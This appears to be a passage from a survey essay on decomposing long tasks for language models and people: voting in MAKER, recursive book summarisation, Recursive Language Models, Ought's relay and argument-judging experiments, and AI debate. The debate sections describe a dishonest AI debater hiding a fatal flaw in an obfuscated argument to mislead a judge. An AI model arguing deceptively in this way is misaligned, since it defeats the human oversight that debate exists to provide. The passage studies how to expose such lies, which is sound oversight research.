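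The formula also assumes that errors are independent. In a preliminary test, the researchers ran the model twice on the same 10,000 moves and found none that it got wrong both times. This is consistent with independence, but a sample of this size would probably miss a very rare position that the model usually gets wrong. The full run gave better evidence. If errors were independent, the first two votes should both have been wrong on no more than one or two moves. They were both wrong on many more when the researchers counted overlong replies and repaired badly formatted ones. Discarding those replies removed many of the shared errors but hardly changed the average error rate, because such replies were rare.

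One move, at step 10,241, took 18 rounds of voting. The right move was to take disk 2 from the third peg. In many replies, the model instead read the list of disks on that peg from the wrong end, mistook disk 14 for the top disk and moved disk 13 onto it. These replies differed in how they wrote the new position, which split the wrong votes between two candidates. The right answer eventually won, and replies collected afterwards increased its lead.

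If the misreading had been the most likely answer, more voting would have made things worse. When p is below one half against a single rival, (1−p)/p is greater than 1, so each increase in k lowers the chance of success. With p = 0.4, the right answer wins 23% of the time at k = 3 and less than 2% at k = 10. Voting can make a model that is usually right almost always right, but it can't correct a mistake that the model usually makes. It repeats a random process and can't establish that a move is right, so *On the Reliability of Networks of AI Agents* (2026), a theoretical paper on error correction among agents, classes it as random redundancy rather than logical certification.

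Sinha and colleagues found that combining parallel answers did not help as much as using a larger model when the task was to keep a running total. This may not conflict with MAKER's result, because MAKER gives each unit a fresh context and an almost certainly correct starting position, while the models in Sinha's study worked through a growing record.

### What the researchers supplied

The prompt contained the complete strategy, so no unit had to work out how to solve the puzzle. Meyerson and colleagues defend this as a way to isolate execution from insight, and they report that models most often suggest this same strategy when they aren't given one. Cognizant, whose AI laboratory led the work, describes the achievement in *Shattering the Illusion* (2025) as "flawless execution of a known plan" and names idea generation, planning and verification as the next step.

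The researchers also chose how to divide the puzzle into steps. Every step had the same form, and they knew the total number before the run began. The rule for each move depends only on the previous move and the positions of 20 disks, so each unit could pass on everything the next one needed in a few lines. The state of a software project has no equally obvious summary.

Under these conditions, MAKER is strong evidence of how far amplification can reach. The theorem on recursive decomposition requires a correct result from every small context, and voting can bring a fallible model close enough to that in practice. If someone can supply a procedure whose steps are simple enough that a model gives the right answer more often than any one wrong answer, making the procedure longer mainly makes it more expensive to run.

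A few lines of code solve the puzzle faster and without errors, which limits the practical value of the result. Meyerson and colleagues fairly reply that they wanted to test reliability over many steps, not to obtain the solution. Still, when a step is so well defined that correct replies match exactly, a conventional program can often do it. Voting would be more useful for steps that require judgement, such as deciding whether two contract clauses conflict. Good answers to such a question differ in wording, so somebody has to decide which count as the same vote. Meyerson and colleagues suggest using a language model for this, which adds another step that can go wrong.

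### Letting the model choose the steps

Kar and Kumar (2025), in *Curriculum Guided Massive Multi Agent System Solving for Robust Long Horizon Tasks*, criticise MAKER for assuming that the boundaries between steps are known in advance. They argue that in real work these boundaries are irregular and somebody has to infer them. Their alternative places 4,096 small agents on a grid, lets them start with easier regions and refers uncertain cases to a larger model. But they also test it on the Towers of Hanoi, and assign each move of the solution to a fixed place on the grid. So although their criticism is sound, their experiment doesn't require the agents to discover the steps either.

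Meyerson and colleagues made a preliminary attempt at multiplying large numbers without giving the system a strategy. Some units propose how to split a problem into two simpler ones and how to combine the answers, and other units vote on the proposals. The system repeats this for each part, down to a fixed depth. Further units solve the smallest problems and combine the results, again with votes on the candidate answers. The voters choose among proposals instead of waiting for exact matches because two good proposals will rarely be identical.

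With gpt-4.1-mini in every role, accuracy rose as the researchers required more votes. The system scored 100% on products of two five-digit numbers and 95% on products of two six-digit numbers, both higher than the same model scored alone. This test is closer to the full problem than the puzzle was, because the model had to produce the decomposition as well as carry it out. But schools teach standard ways to split up a multiplication, and a language model will have seen them many times in training. Voting can help such a model settle on a sensible split. For a task with no familiar method, few of the units may propose or recognise the right split, and a larger vote would then favour the wrong one.

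## Summarising books and answering questions about very long texts

Unlike solving the Towers of Hanoi, summarising a novel has no known rule. The obvious approach is to cut the book by length, process each piece separately and combine the results. This assumes that each piece makes enough sense without the rest of the book, and whether it does depends a good deal on what the reader wants to know.

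### How GPT-3 summarised a novel

Wu, Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI, including Christiano, trained GPT-3 to summarise whole novels, although it could read only 2,048 tokens at once (*Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback*, 2021).

A program cut each book into about 200 passages of roughly 600 tokens, and the model summarised each passage in at most 128 tokens. The program then joined 10 to 13 neighbouring summaries into a new text for the model to summarise, and repeated this until one summary was left. Most books took four rounds. The final summary had at most 384 tokens, so a novel of about 120,000 tokens shrank by a factor of more than 300. The model also saw as many of its summaries of the preceding passages as would fit, to help it keep track of names and events from earlier pages.

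The rule for cutting up the text was fixed, so the model only had to learn to summarise. People first wrote summaries for it to imitate. They then compared pairs of its summaries, and further training steered the model towards the kind they preferred. They judged each summary only against the text the model had been given. In the later rounds that text was a string of earlier summaries, so a person usually couldn't tell if one of those summaries misreported the book.

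A person needed over 12 hours to read a whole book and another hour to summarise it, more than 50 times as long as one of these small tasks took. Wu and colleagues describe their method as a version of iterated amplification, because the model's summaries of short passages helped people train it on longer stretches. They didn't distil the result into a model that reads a whole book at once. Such a model would have needed a far larger context and saved little computation, since most of the computation was in the first round.

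A model trained only on the first 10 to 13 passages of each book, and on the summary that joins them, did about as well as one trained on every level of summary. This is encouraging for iterated amplification because the skill carried over to levels the model wasn't trained on.

### Ratings and faults

Wu and colleagues tested their models on 40 popular books from 2020, too recent for GPT-3 to have seen. Two people read each book, summarised it, and rated the models' summaries and each other's on a scale from 1 to 7. Over 5% of the best model's summaries got a 6 and over 15% got a 5. Some human summaries scored no higher than that, but the human average was well above the model's. Whole-book summaries also got lower ratings than the individual steps, as one would expect if mistakes accumulate from round to round.

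Readers complained most often that the summaries confused characters and credited them with each other's actions. Many summaries listed minor events and missed the point of the story. One summary of Barack Obama's memoir *A Promised Land* never mentioned that he was president. The model also gave too much space to the early chapters and handled flashbacks poorly. It did better on non-fiction, with all six non-fiction books ranking in the top 11 of the 40.

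A stronger model would avoid some of these faults, but others come from splitting the book into passages. In one passage of *Pride and Prejudice*, a man asks the heroine for her hand. The rest of the chapter shows that he wants to dance, but the model was given only that passage and reported a proposal of marriage. A detail in a mystery may look trivial until a much later chapter, by which time the summary has dropped it. Love or resentment may build up through dozens of small signs, none of them important enough for a chapter summary.

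A smaller experiment gives the best measure of what the summaries lost. Wu and colleagues took 100 questions about books and film scripts and checked whether the final summaries contained the answers. Ordinary summaries contained 10 of them. When the researchers added the question to the prompt at every step, the summaries contained 29. The text, the model and the way the text was divided were the same, so the improvement came from telling the model what to look for. But the system had to go through the whole book again for each new question. Both figures are probably too low, because many questions seemed to be about a different book from the one supplied.

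### Keeping the text outside the model

The theorem on recursive decomposition assumes that every unit can read the full input, which is impossible for a text of ten million tokens. *Recursive Language Models* (Zhang, Kraska and Khattab, 2025) describes a run-time system in which no unit has to read the full input.

A program first stores the text as a variable in a Python session. The main model receives only the text's length, a short extract and instructions for accessing the rest. It then writes code, perhaps to print the first 500 characters, search for a name or split the text at chapter headings. The program runs the code and shows the model a shortened version of the output, so that long output can't fill the model's context. The code can also send any passage to another model call and store the reply in a variable. The main model repeats these steps until it has an answer. It can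 assemble the answer from stored replies, so the answer may be longer than anything the model could write in one go.

Code can make these calls inside a loop, so a few lines can request the same judgement on thousands of passages. A model that has to write out every request can delegate only a handful of tasks.

In one run, GPT-5 had to find the winner of a beauty pageant at a town festival named after a fish stew. The evidence was somewhere in 1,000 documents with 8.3 million tokens. GPT-5 guessed the names of some Filipino dishes and searched for them, along with words such as "festival". It found a promising article, had another model call extract the winner's name, and made two more calls to check it. The run cost eight cents, and no model read most of the documents.

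### Scores and costs

Zhang and colleagues tested the system on four sets of questions. To answer a BrowseComp-Plus question, the system has to piece together facts from several of 1,000 documents. CodeQA has multiple-choice questions about large collections of program code. In OOLONG, the system gets a long list of trivia questions and has to say, for instance, whether more of them call for a number than for a definition. OOLONG-Pairs uses similar lists in which each question belongs to a numbered user, and the system has to find every pair of users whose questions meet some condition.

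The table shows results for GPT-5, with the average cost per task in brackets. The smaller GPT-5-mini handled the extra calls. Scores are percentages of correct answers, except for OOLONG-Pairs, where missing pairs and wrong pairs both lower the score.

| Test | Length in tokens | Single call | Running summary | Text outside, no extra calls | Text outside, extra calls |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CodeQA | 23,000 to 4.2 million | 24.0 ($0.13) | 58.0 ($1.31) | 58.0 ($0.18) | 62.0 ($0.11) |
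| BrowseComp-Plus | 6 to 11 million | 0.0 | 70.5 ($0.57) | 88.0 ($0.44) | 91.3 ($0.99) |
| OOLONG | 131,000 | 44.0 ($0.14) | 46.0 ($0.13) | 36.0 ($0.37) | 56.0 ($0.43) |
| OOLONG-Pairs | 32,000 | 0.1 ($0.16) | 0.1 ($0.13) | 43.9 ($0.69) | 58.0 ($0.33) |

A single call scored zero on BrowseComp-Plus because the documents didn't fit into GPT-5's context of 272,000 tokens. The lists in OOLONG-Pairs fit easily, and GPT-5 still got almost nothing right, so a larger context isn't enough on its own. The running summary, which condenses the text whenever the context fills up, helped a great deal with finding facts but hardly at all with the two tests that depend on nearly every line.

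On CodeQA and BrowseComp-Plus, where the task was to find something, most of the gain came from keeping the text outside the model's context and searching it, rather than from the extra calls. OpenCode, an ordinary coding agent, scored slightly higher than the recursive system on both (64.0 and 94.0) when it had the text in a file. On OOLONG, the extra calls added 20 points because keyword search can't reliably distinguish questions that ask for a person from those that ask for a place. Without those calls, the system did worse than a single call to the model.

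With Qwen3-Coder-480B, an open model, the recursive system again beat a single call on all four tests, by 12 points on OOLONG and 23 on OOLONG-Pairs. The median run with GPT-5 cost less than a single call, but the average cost was higher because a few runs went on for a very long time.

### Where recursion made things worse

Qwen3-Coder scored 66.0 on CodeQA without extra calls and 56.0 with them. When those calls could make further calls, Qwen3-Coder's OOLONG score fell from 48.0 to 26.0, while GPT-5's OOLONG-Pairs score rose from 58.0 to 76.0 with two more levels of calls. Zhang and colleagues attribute the difference to Qwen3-Coder's frequent coding mistakes, which recur at each additional level.

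They also tried the system on LongCoT-mini, a set of hard problems with interdependent steps. With GPT-5.2, the overall score rose from 38.7 to 50.6, but the mathematics score fell from 26.0 to 5.6 and the computer science score from 40.4 to 11.0. The researchers then added instructions to list the subproblems and their dependencies, pass each subproblem to a separate call, and check every answer before using it. The mathematics score rose to 32.0, computer science to 46.0 and the overall score to 65.6. Similar instructions made GPT-5.2 worse overall when it worked in a single call. So the system, much like MAKER, could carry out a good decomposition that it hadn't found itself.

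Some of this skill is easy to teach. Zhang and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on about 1,000 runs from the much larger Qwen3-Coder and improved the smaller model's scores by a median of 28%. The smaller model learned how to search and divide a text, but it still had to do so for every question, unlike a model distilled in iterated amplification.

Wang (2026), in *Think, But Don't Overthink*, repeated two of the tests with the open models DeepSeek v3.2 and Kimi K2. In a single call, both models found a phrase hidden in a long text every time. With the recursive system, DeepSeek's accuracy fell to 85% with one level of recursion and 70% with two. Kimi's fell to 90% with either. DeepSeek's average time rose from 3.6 seconds to 89 seconds with one level and 345 seconds with two. On OOLONG, Kimi scored 86.6 in a single call and 60.0 with the recursive system.

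The zero in DeepSeek's apparent improvement on OOLONG, from 0 to 42.1, is misleading. Wang found that in single calls the model had worked out the answers but written them in the wrong format. Bad formatting also explains some of the recursive system's losses. Each condition had only 20 questions and one run, so the drop from 100% to 85% amounts to three answers. The texts in Wang's OOLONG test were also at most half as long as those in the original. The study still supports the sensible rule of not cutting up a text that the model can already handle whole.

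When the two-level system was asked for the "magic numbers" in one text, it ignored the text and listed the magic numbers of nuclear physics. A missing word may have contributed, since the question as Wang prints it asks for the magic numbers "for unknown". But the main model had access to the whole text and still answered from memory, which is a risk whenever a model chooses what to read.

### Questions that survive cutting

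Suppose that a program cuts a text into parts x₁ to x₁₀₀. A question survives the cutting if a short note on each part, g(xᵢ), is enough for some rule h to give the right answer:

answer = h(g(x₁), g(x₂), …, g(x₁₀₀)).

To count the letters that a heroine receives, g counts them in one part and h adds up the counts. To find a phrase, g reports whether the part contains it. To compute an average, h needs a total and a count from each part. Counting the different characters is harder, because adding up the counts from each part would count most characters many times. Each note has to list names instead, and h has to treat Lizzy and Elizabeth as the same person.

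In all these cases g depends on the question. Notes taken before the question is known may leave out information needed to answer it, and later reasoning can't restore it. *Recursive Language Models Generalize Out of Domain* uses Π(x) for whatever a model is given of a full record x, whether a running summary, a sliding window or a set of retrieved passages. If two books have the same Π but different correct answers, a model given only Π can't answer correctly for both.

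A chapter summary can leave out a detail that turns out to matter later in the book. Suppose two versions of a detective story differ only in whether the suspect signs a hotel register with his left or right hand in chapter 3. A good summary of that chapter omits this, so it is the same for both versions. In chapter 40, a doctor explains that the killer was left-handed, which clears the suspect in one version but not the other. Someone who has read only the summaries can't tell which version they have. Notes that one person hands to the next have the same weakness.

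### What 100 summaries can't show about 4,950 pairs

A contradiction in a long text may not be visible in any single part. For example, a witness mentions in part 7 that he spent the night of the murder in Paris, but a hotel bill in part 83 shows he was in London. A text split into 100 parts has 100 × 99 / 2 = 4,950 pairs of parts that could contain such a contradiction, and 161,700 groups of three. If the parts are summarised independently and without the question in mind, the summaries can't be expected to keep both remarks, because neither looks odd by itself.

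If somebody does foresee the question, the pairs are no obstacle, because the model call that reads each part can list who was where and when, and a program can compare the entries. Zhang and colleagues designed OOLONG-Pairs so that the work grows with the square of the text's length, but the language model's share needn't grow that fast. In one of their runs, Qwen3-Coder had other model calls label the 787 questions in batches of 100. Ordinary code then picked out the 131 users who met the condition and listed all 8,515 pairs. The task named the categories in advance, so the model needed to judge each question once and never had to judge a pair. A high score on this test is therefore little evidence that a system can find contradictions nobody is looking for.

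That run also failed for a reason unrelated to pairs. A variable held the finished list, but the model kept redoing the work and finally wrote out a different, wrong answer.

Without foresight, a system can compare every pair of original passages. For a novel of 120,000 tokens in 100 parts, this means reading about 12 million tokens. At the price that Zhang and colleagues use for GPT-5-mini, about 25 cents per million tokens, that would cost around three dollars. For a collection of 10 million tokens in parts of the same size, it would cost over 20,000 dollars. If the model wrongly flagged a contradiction in 1% of harmless pairs, it would also raise about 50 false alarms for the novel alone.

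So an ideal tree of units can find the contradiction in the novel, and even a real one would have the resources to try. A slowly growing resentment is harder to find, because there may be no pair of passages that shows it. Once a reader suspects it, a system can check each part of the book for coldness between the two characters, and the answers will combine well. But a reader who meets each sign separately may never suspect it. Irony can be difficult in the same way, when a harmless sentence is funny only to someone who remembers what the speaker did 200 pages earlier.

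One possible remedy is to let later discoveries change what a system looks for in earlier parts. Wu and colleagues' model could not do this because only the first round had access to the book. A recursive system can return to the original at any time if something prompts it to. Guha, Mukherjee and colleagues (2026), in *State Representation and Termination for Recursive Reasoning Systems*, propose that such systems keep an explicit record of claims, the evidence for them, contradictions and open questions, so that an unresolved point can direct the next search. They illustrate the idea with a small mathematical example. Such a record would expose the witness's lie if it included both accounts of where he was, but a person or model would again have to judge them worth recording.

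## People solving problems ten minutes at a time

When a system of language models fails at a divided task, the cause may be the model or the way the task was divided. Experiments with people make it easier to tell which, because we know a competent programmer can read notes, reason and write code. Nobody can build the ideal tree of people, but Ought ran two small experiments with ordinary participants.

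### A relay of programmers

From September to November 2018, programmers took turns at problems from Project Euler, a website that sets mathematical puzzles and automatically checks the answers. One puzzle asks how many ways there are to write 100 as a sum of at least two positive integers. A solver needs both an idea and a working program. The idea here might be to group the sums by their largest term, since removing that term leaves a smaller problem of the same kind. Ought estimated that one of its programmers would need 20 to 90 minutes to solve such a problem alone.

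Each player in the relay had ten minutes. The first player received only the puzzle, and left notes in a shared document and code in a shared editor. The next player, who had seen none of this work, took over both. The relay ended when somebody computed the right answer. In total, 103 volunteers began 40 problems, worked for 48 hours and solved four. Only 25 of the problems had more than five players.

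The players solved only four of the 40 problems in 48 hours of work. That is an average of 72 minutes per problem, which is within the range that one person would have needed. Fifteen of the problems got 50 minutes or less, and one person working alone would probably have failed to solve some of those in the same time. Ought had no comparison group of people working alone, and concluded only that a relay of inexperienced players is probably less efficient than one person.

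The longest chain had 41 players, who worked for nearly seven hours in total. Their puzzle asked how many numbers contain every digit from 0 to 9 and have neighbouring digits that differ by one. The program kept a record of the digits a number had used so far, but one line marked the first digit as unused. A program with that fault would reject 9876543210, for example, because its only 9 comes first. The players made substantial progress, but nobody fixed the faulty line. Ten minutes was too short for a player to understand both the puzzle and the program, which was necessary to find the fault.

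Other hand-overs went well. On a puzzle called Prize Strings, players quickly built on one another's work and reached the answer. One participant recalled making the most progress when the previous player had left a clear next step. For a puzzle about primes, that step was to write a fast test of whether a number is prime, which a programmer can do in ten minutes without understanding the rest of the puzzle. At other times the same participant spent the whole turn reading a ten-page document that recorded every earlier attempt but gave no next step. Players began to label their notes and cross out dead ends so that others could skip them, and some used their turns to tidy the document.

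If catching up takes r minutes, a ten-minute turn leaves 10 − r minutes for new work. As notes pile up, r rises, and once it reaches ten, further players add nothing. The relay can continue only if somebody shortens the notes without losing what later players will need. Summarising novels posed the same difficulty. In the Towers of Hanoi, by contrast, the next unit needed only the position of the disks.

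The relay tested only part of factored cognition, because every player could see the whole puzzle and they worked one after another rather than on a tree of subtasks. In 2019 Ought moved on to software that arranges subtasks in a tree and shows each participant only one.

### Judging one step of an argument

In *Evaluating Arguments One Step at a Time* (2020), Ought split up the work of checking an argument rather than the work of finding an answer. An expert read one of Roger Ebert's film reviews and wrote a claim about it, such as that the film takes a progressive stance on gender relations. The expert had to be at least 90% sure that the claim was true or at least 90% sure that it was false. The expert then gathered evidence to support the claim, even if it was false, and a second expert chose quotations from the review to rebut that evidence.

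The judges never saw the whole review. At depth 0 they saw only the claim, and at depth 1 they also saw quotations for and against it. At depth 2 the claim rested on several subclaims, each with its own quotations, and a judge saw only one step. Some judges decided whether the quotations supported a subclaim. Others assumed the subclaims were true and decided whether the main claim followed. Ought accepted a claim only if every step passed.

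| Depth | Accuracy | True claims accepted | False claims accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 55% | 2 of 25 | 0 of 26 |
| 1 | 65% | 9 of 25 | 2 of 26 |
| 2 | 69% | 10 of 24 | 1 of 25 |

The difference between depths 1 and 2 is about two claims. Ought also chose how to combine the judges' scores and how high a score a step needed after seeing the data, separately for each depth. With two other settings, accuracy at depth 2 was 59% and 55%. The experiment gives some evidence that judges can use an argument that has been split into pieces, but none that a second level of splitting improves the result.

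Judges disagreed widely about the same step. They also tended to believe what they read, and their average rating for most claims was above 50% even when the experts thought the claim false. As with MAKER's votes, adding more judges can't correct an error that most of them share. Rejecting an argument for a single weak step also makes it easy to reject sound arguments. An argument at depth 2 had 4.2 steps on average, so if each sound step had an independent 81% chance of passing, about 41% of true claims would survive, which is close to the 42% that Ought accepted.

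Some mistakes came from cutting up the text. One false claim was that a film was about high-school activists. The reviewer had described the characters as "rich kids" and "slumming brats", meaning immature adults, but the quoted phrases could also describe teenagers. Hints about the characters' age were spread across the review, and no short quotation contained enough of them to make it clear.

In another case, the claim was that a reviewer was glad to see a film's political statement spread around the world despite a ban in China. The subclaims were that the film was political and that the reviewer was excited to see it spread, but the reviewer was actually excited about its artistic treatment of history. Judges missed this gap in the evidence, and the second expert could not point it out because rebuttals could only be quotations and there was nothing to quote. Ought proposed allowing claims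 in rebuttals too.

Ought's staff wrote the claims and arguments, and they chose claims that suited two levels of evidence. Results could well be worse for claims from another source.

### Why checking may be easier to divide

The relay players had to work out how to divide the problem, while the film judges received an argument that someone had already divided. The person who builds an argument can know the whole subject, and only the judges have to work with fragments. A critic also has less to do than a solver, because refuting an argument that depends on every step requires finding only one false step.

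Irving, Christiano and Amodei built on this in 2018 by proposing debate, in which two AI systems argue about an answer and a person judges. If every claim rests on ten subclaims, there are a million claims six levels down. A debate follows a single path through them, because the critic picks one subclaim to dispute at each level. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a large change to a program. The critic says that one function returns a wrong value. The defender traces the function step by step, and the critic disputes a call to a software library. Eventually they disagree only about which version of the library is in use, which the judge can look up without understanding the program.

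Some evidence suggests that an opponent helps. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) summarizes earlier experiments in which human and model judges were more accurate after a debate than after questioning a single adviser who had to defend the wrong answer half the time. When the advisers were people, they caused many of the judges' errors by obscuring the relevant evidence. But these comparisons can't establish that a critic would find one bad claim among a million.

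### Flaws that nobody can find

*Debate update* (Barnes and Christiano, 2020) describes tests of debate in which people argued about physics problems before judges who knew less physics. A dishonest debater could often produce a long argument with a fatal error that was very hard to locate. The honest opponent knew the conclusion was wrong but couldn't say which step had failed. Barnes and Christiano call this the obfuscated arguments problem.

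Barnes and Christiano illustrate this with RSA-2048, a 617-digit number that is the product of two large primes. A fast test proves that the number isn't prime without revealing its factors. Suppose a dishonest debater says it is prime, arguing that it has no prime factor below some number X and none above X. At least one of these claims must be false. An opponent who could always tell which half of a range contained the smaller factor could find that factor in about a thousand halvings, but no known method can do this in a practical amount of time. The opponent can therefore say only that each claim might be wrong. Barnes and Christiano don't expect this argument to fool a judge, who could learn that factoring is hard. They found it much harder to tell the dishonest physics arguments from honest ones.

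A judge can't reject every long argument that somebody doubts, because a dishonest critic can always say that a sound argument probably has a mistake somewhere. Random checks help only if errors are common. 100 checks will almost certainly find an error if a tenth of the steps are wrong, but they have only a one in 10,000 chance if one step in a million is wrong. Barnes and Christiano conclude that we can trust a long argument only if it is small enough to search or if many of its steps would have to be wrong for the conclusion to be wrong.

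Amplification has the same problem when a decomposition includes questions the model can't answer, as Barnes described in a comment on the work. If the model gives plausible answers anyway, the result can look just like that of a good decomposition, and someone would have to expand the entire tree to tell them apart. That would lose the labour iterated amplification saves by expanding one layer at a time.

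Barnes and Christiano also point out that experts are often justified in being 90% sure of something even when they can't write an argument a layperson could check. Their confidence may come from years of experience with similar cases.

### Betting on where the flaw is

Brown-Cohen and colleagues try to solve the problem by giving the critic an easier task. In their version of debate, one system, the prover, splits a claim into subclaims. The other, the estimator, only has to assign probabilities to the subclaims, not find the flaw. The prover picks a subclaim and says whether its probability is too high or too low, and the debate continues from there until a person judges the final claim. If the prover was right about the direction, it gains points in proportion to the estimator's error. If it was wrong, it loses points.

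Suppose an argument depends on ten subclaims, exactly one of which is false, and neither side knows which. The estimator can give each subclaim a 90% chance of being true while maintaining that they can't all be true. If the prover picks one and bets that 90% is too low, it gains 0.1 the nine times in ten that the subclaim is true and loses 0.9 the one time it is false. The average gain is zero, so the prover can't profit from an error it can't locate.

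If all ten subclaims are true, the same bet gains 0.1 every time. But with 100 subclaims, the estimator can reject the conclusion by doubting each one by only 1%, and an honest prover gains only 0.01 from each bet. The method therefore requires arguments whose conclusions remain credible when there are small doubts about many subclaims. Brown-Cohen and colleagues call a decomposition ρ-stable if, for every ε, the conclusion has at most a ρε chance of being wrong whenever each sub-answer has at most an ε chance of being wrong.

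An argument that needs all of its q subclaims has ρ = q. A conclusion that rests on a majority of studies can be much more stable. If two thirds of all studies support a drug, critics would have to overturn a sixth of all studies, which is a quarter of the supporting ones, to change the majority. This gives ρ = 4, however many studies there are.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that an honest prover can win if it has a stable decomposition into questions it can answer. They also prove that, averaged over many questions, an honest estimator can defeat a dishonest prover without much more computation than the prover uses, even if the argument is unstable. The current version of the paper corrects an error in the main theorem of an earlier one. However, a prover with a correct but unstable argument loses. The bound on the estimator's computation also contains a factor of 2³ᑫ, where q is the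 number of subclaims in a step. This factor is about a billion for ten subclaims, so each step can have only a few subclaims.

*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) describes a simpler method for the same class of problems. The critic either shows that an argument is too sensitive to small errors, which ends the debate, or picks a subclaim at random, with probabilities that depend on the argument's structure. Suppose a debater says 66 of 99 papers support a conclusion when fewer than half do. At least 17 of those 66 are then misreported, so picking one of the 66 at random finds a misreported paper at least a quarter of the time. If the claim about each paper rests on 99 further claims in the same way, for five levels in total, the critic reaches a false claim at the bottom in at least one debate in 1,024. About 5,000 debates would expose the lie with over 99% probability,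 although there are 9.5 billion claims at the bottom. This guarantee holds for each question, not just on average.

If the debater says that 50 of the 99 papers support the conclusion, a single error changes the result, so the critic may have to check all 50. Li and colleagues prove that no protocol can do substantially better if it can learn about human judgement only by asking for individual verdicts.

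Conclusions that rest on plenty of separate evidence are therefore good candidates for checking in pieces. Long proofs and programs in which every line matters are poor candidates, including the program that 41 relay players failed to get right. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest leaving mathematical subclaims to software that verifies proofs, and a programmer can run tests. Testing the relay program on 9876543210 would have revealed the error immediately.

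### Wentworth's evidence from firms

John Wentworth, an AI safety researcher, argued in 2022 that the relay's result was predictable because companies provide the same evidence every day. He called his essay a rant and warned that it was deliberately one-sided and harsher than his considered opinion.

One of Wentworth's examples is a business owner who needs a contract. He expects an owner who also knows the law to get a better contract than an owner working with a lawyer. He had seen the same thing with product designers and software engineers. A reliable way to combine two people's knowledge would be worth a great deal of money, and people have had centuries to look for one. He thinks bureaucracies fail because they lack good coordination and good interfaces between their parts, even though most of their staff are honestly trying to help.

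An engineer in the same discussion gave a more specific reason. Ten people can design a better device than any one of them could, but only if they keep explaining things to one another until they all understand much of the same material. The best fix for a laser fault may be to change an algorithm, and a problem with a chip may disappear when somebody realises the customer needs something slightly different. The engineer expected such a project to collapse if the ten were replaced by 100 people with a tenth of the time each.

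This objection is stronger than the comparison with bureaucracies because it would apply even if everybody cooperated perfectly. The parts of a device look separate at first, but the best solution turns out to involve more than one of them. An ideal tree could include a question about every pair of parts, much as it could include a comparison of every pair of passages in a novel. But the unit given the question about the laser and the algorithm would need to know enough about both to recognise a good answer.

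Wentworth also cited the relay, based on a participant's account. As he told it, players had about five minutes each (he wasn't sure of the figure), the shared document was mostly useless, and progress mostly didn't accumulate. Eventually one person, usually the same one, would ignore the document and solve the whole puzzle in a single turn. He thought this basically matched the official report. The report does describe messy notes and slow progress, but it describes ten-minute turns and doesn't mention a lone solver. It also describes players who built on earlier work, both on Prize Strings and on a puzzle that seven people advanced without finishing. The participant's story may be true of some chains, but the report doesn't support it as a description of the whole experiment.

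### What the relay leaves open

Practice might have helped the players a lot, since they were mostly strangers with no agreed method. Ought allowed that experienced teams might do better. Designers of a system that uses copies of one model can also work out a careful protocol once and give it to every copy, while a firm has to train each employee. Wentworth agreed but replied that if so much depends on the protocol, researchers should make it central to their proposals and test it on people. Large software projects by coding agents test the idea more directly.

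The relay was also tiny compared with the tree that a model approximates through iterated amplification, which has about 2¹⁰⁰ units after 100 rounds with two subquestions each. Wentworth answered that real organisations seem to get worse as they grow, and that one could defend any idea by supposing that everything changes at an enormous scale. Neither side has evidence from anything close to that size.

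One supporter of factored cognition had predicted the poor result before the first relay. The supporter expected a relay to take more than 50 times as long as one person on one of the harder puzzles, or about 1,500 turns, because explaining a half-finished solution seemed difficult even between two copies of the same person. The supporter was more hopeful about 45-minute puzzles, and later said that 30-minute turns would have made the approach look much more promising. A relay that stops after 41 turns can't refute this view, and everyone seems to agree that very short turns are inefficient.

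Some defenders say that Ought deliberately chose hard cases. It discussed tasks such as solving the hardest exercise in a textbook with participants who hadn't read the book, because success would have been strong evidence for the safety scheme. Failure at such a task doesn't show that easier ones would fail too. This defence is weaker for the relay, since one person could have solved most of the puzzles in an afternoon and it was the time limit that made them hard.

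People disagree about how much shared goals would help coordination. Economists usually say firms and markets are inefficient because people want different things and may hide what they know. Copies of one person working toward the same goal wouldn't have that reason to deceive one another. Wentworth replied that he had seen plenty of coordination problems in start-ups of about 20 people who basically wanted the same thing. Even with a shared goal, people have to find out who knows what and which work was useful.

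Another participant supported him with an example from a shared house during the pandemic. The housemates trusted one another, yet they spent hours each week negotiating rules about infection risk. Then they agreed that anyone could take a risk by paying the house a dollar for each one-in-a-million chance of infection. Most of the negotiation stopped, because everyone could see from the price how much a risk mattered to the others. People with shared goals have no motive to mislead one another, but they can still lack this kind of information. Copies of one person would know more about each other than housemates do, but they wouldn't know what another copy had just learned.

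Wentworth expected that a small team of copies of himself would do far better than he could alone. He thought a larger group would also manage, mainly because it wouldn't use many of its members. So the disagreement is mostly about large numbers of people or models with very little time each.

### Programming and writing with a crowd

Microtask programming also uses very short turns, with better results than the relay. *Large-Scale Microtask Programming* (Aghayi, 2020) describes a trial in which nine developers working on a to-do-list service completed 350 tasks and correctly implemented 27 of the 34 required behaviours. The median task took less than five minutes, which is half a relay turn. In a controlled experiment with 28 developers, those given microtasks needed less time to get started than those given ordinary programming tasks, and the approach shortened the time to a finished product.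 Aghayi and LaToza (2022) report that experiment in full and see the main benefit in projects where speed matters most.

Unlike the relay players, these developers had a client who, before the work began, had listed the functions of the service and described what each should do. In an example from Aghayi and LaToza, a developer receives a short description of one function and some unfinished code, identifies a missing behaviour, writes a test for it and adds the behaviour to the code. The description replaces pages of notes, and the tests can reveal a mistake to somebody who doesn't understand the whole program.

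The Japanese telecommunications company NTT used the method for a project of 8,000 lines. According to *Can Microtask Programming Work in Industry?* (2020), NTT broke the project's specifications into "micro-specifications" during detailed design. Workers found the approach unfamiliar at first, and Aghayi reports that it was useful to have dedicated developers manage the microtasks. So five-minute turns were enough to write much of the code, but the design came from people who could consider more of the project at once.

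Crowds have had more trouble when they had to make the plan themselves. In the Turkomatic system, online workers were asked to divide a complex task and then carry out the parts. According to the notes in 1Cademy's *Crowdsourcing Workflows*, unsupervised workers struggled with planning, but crowds succeeded at a wider range of tasks when the researchers recruited more knowledgeable workers and the person who set the task could correct the plan along the way. Retelny, Valentine and Bernstein (2018), in *No Workflow Can Ever Be Enough*, argue that crowdsourcing workflows constrain complex work.

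A plan that changes during the work can do better. In *Mechanical Novel* (Kim, Sterman and colleagues, 2016), online workers wrote short stories by alternating between considering the draft to choose a broad goal for improving it and turning that goal into small tasks. In a field experiment, this produced better stories than repeated improvements without such goals. The relay resembled the weaker process, since no turn was set aside for deciding what the work needed next. But a worker can read a short story in one sitting before choosing a goal for it, and nobody can do the same with a subject that takes years to learn.

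## Writing a physics textbook when no contributor understands the physics

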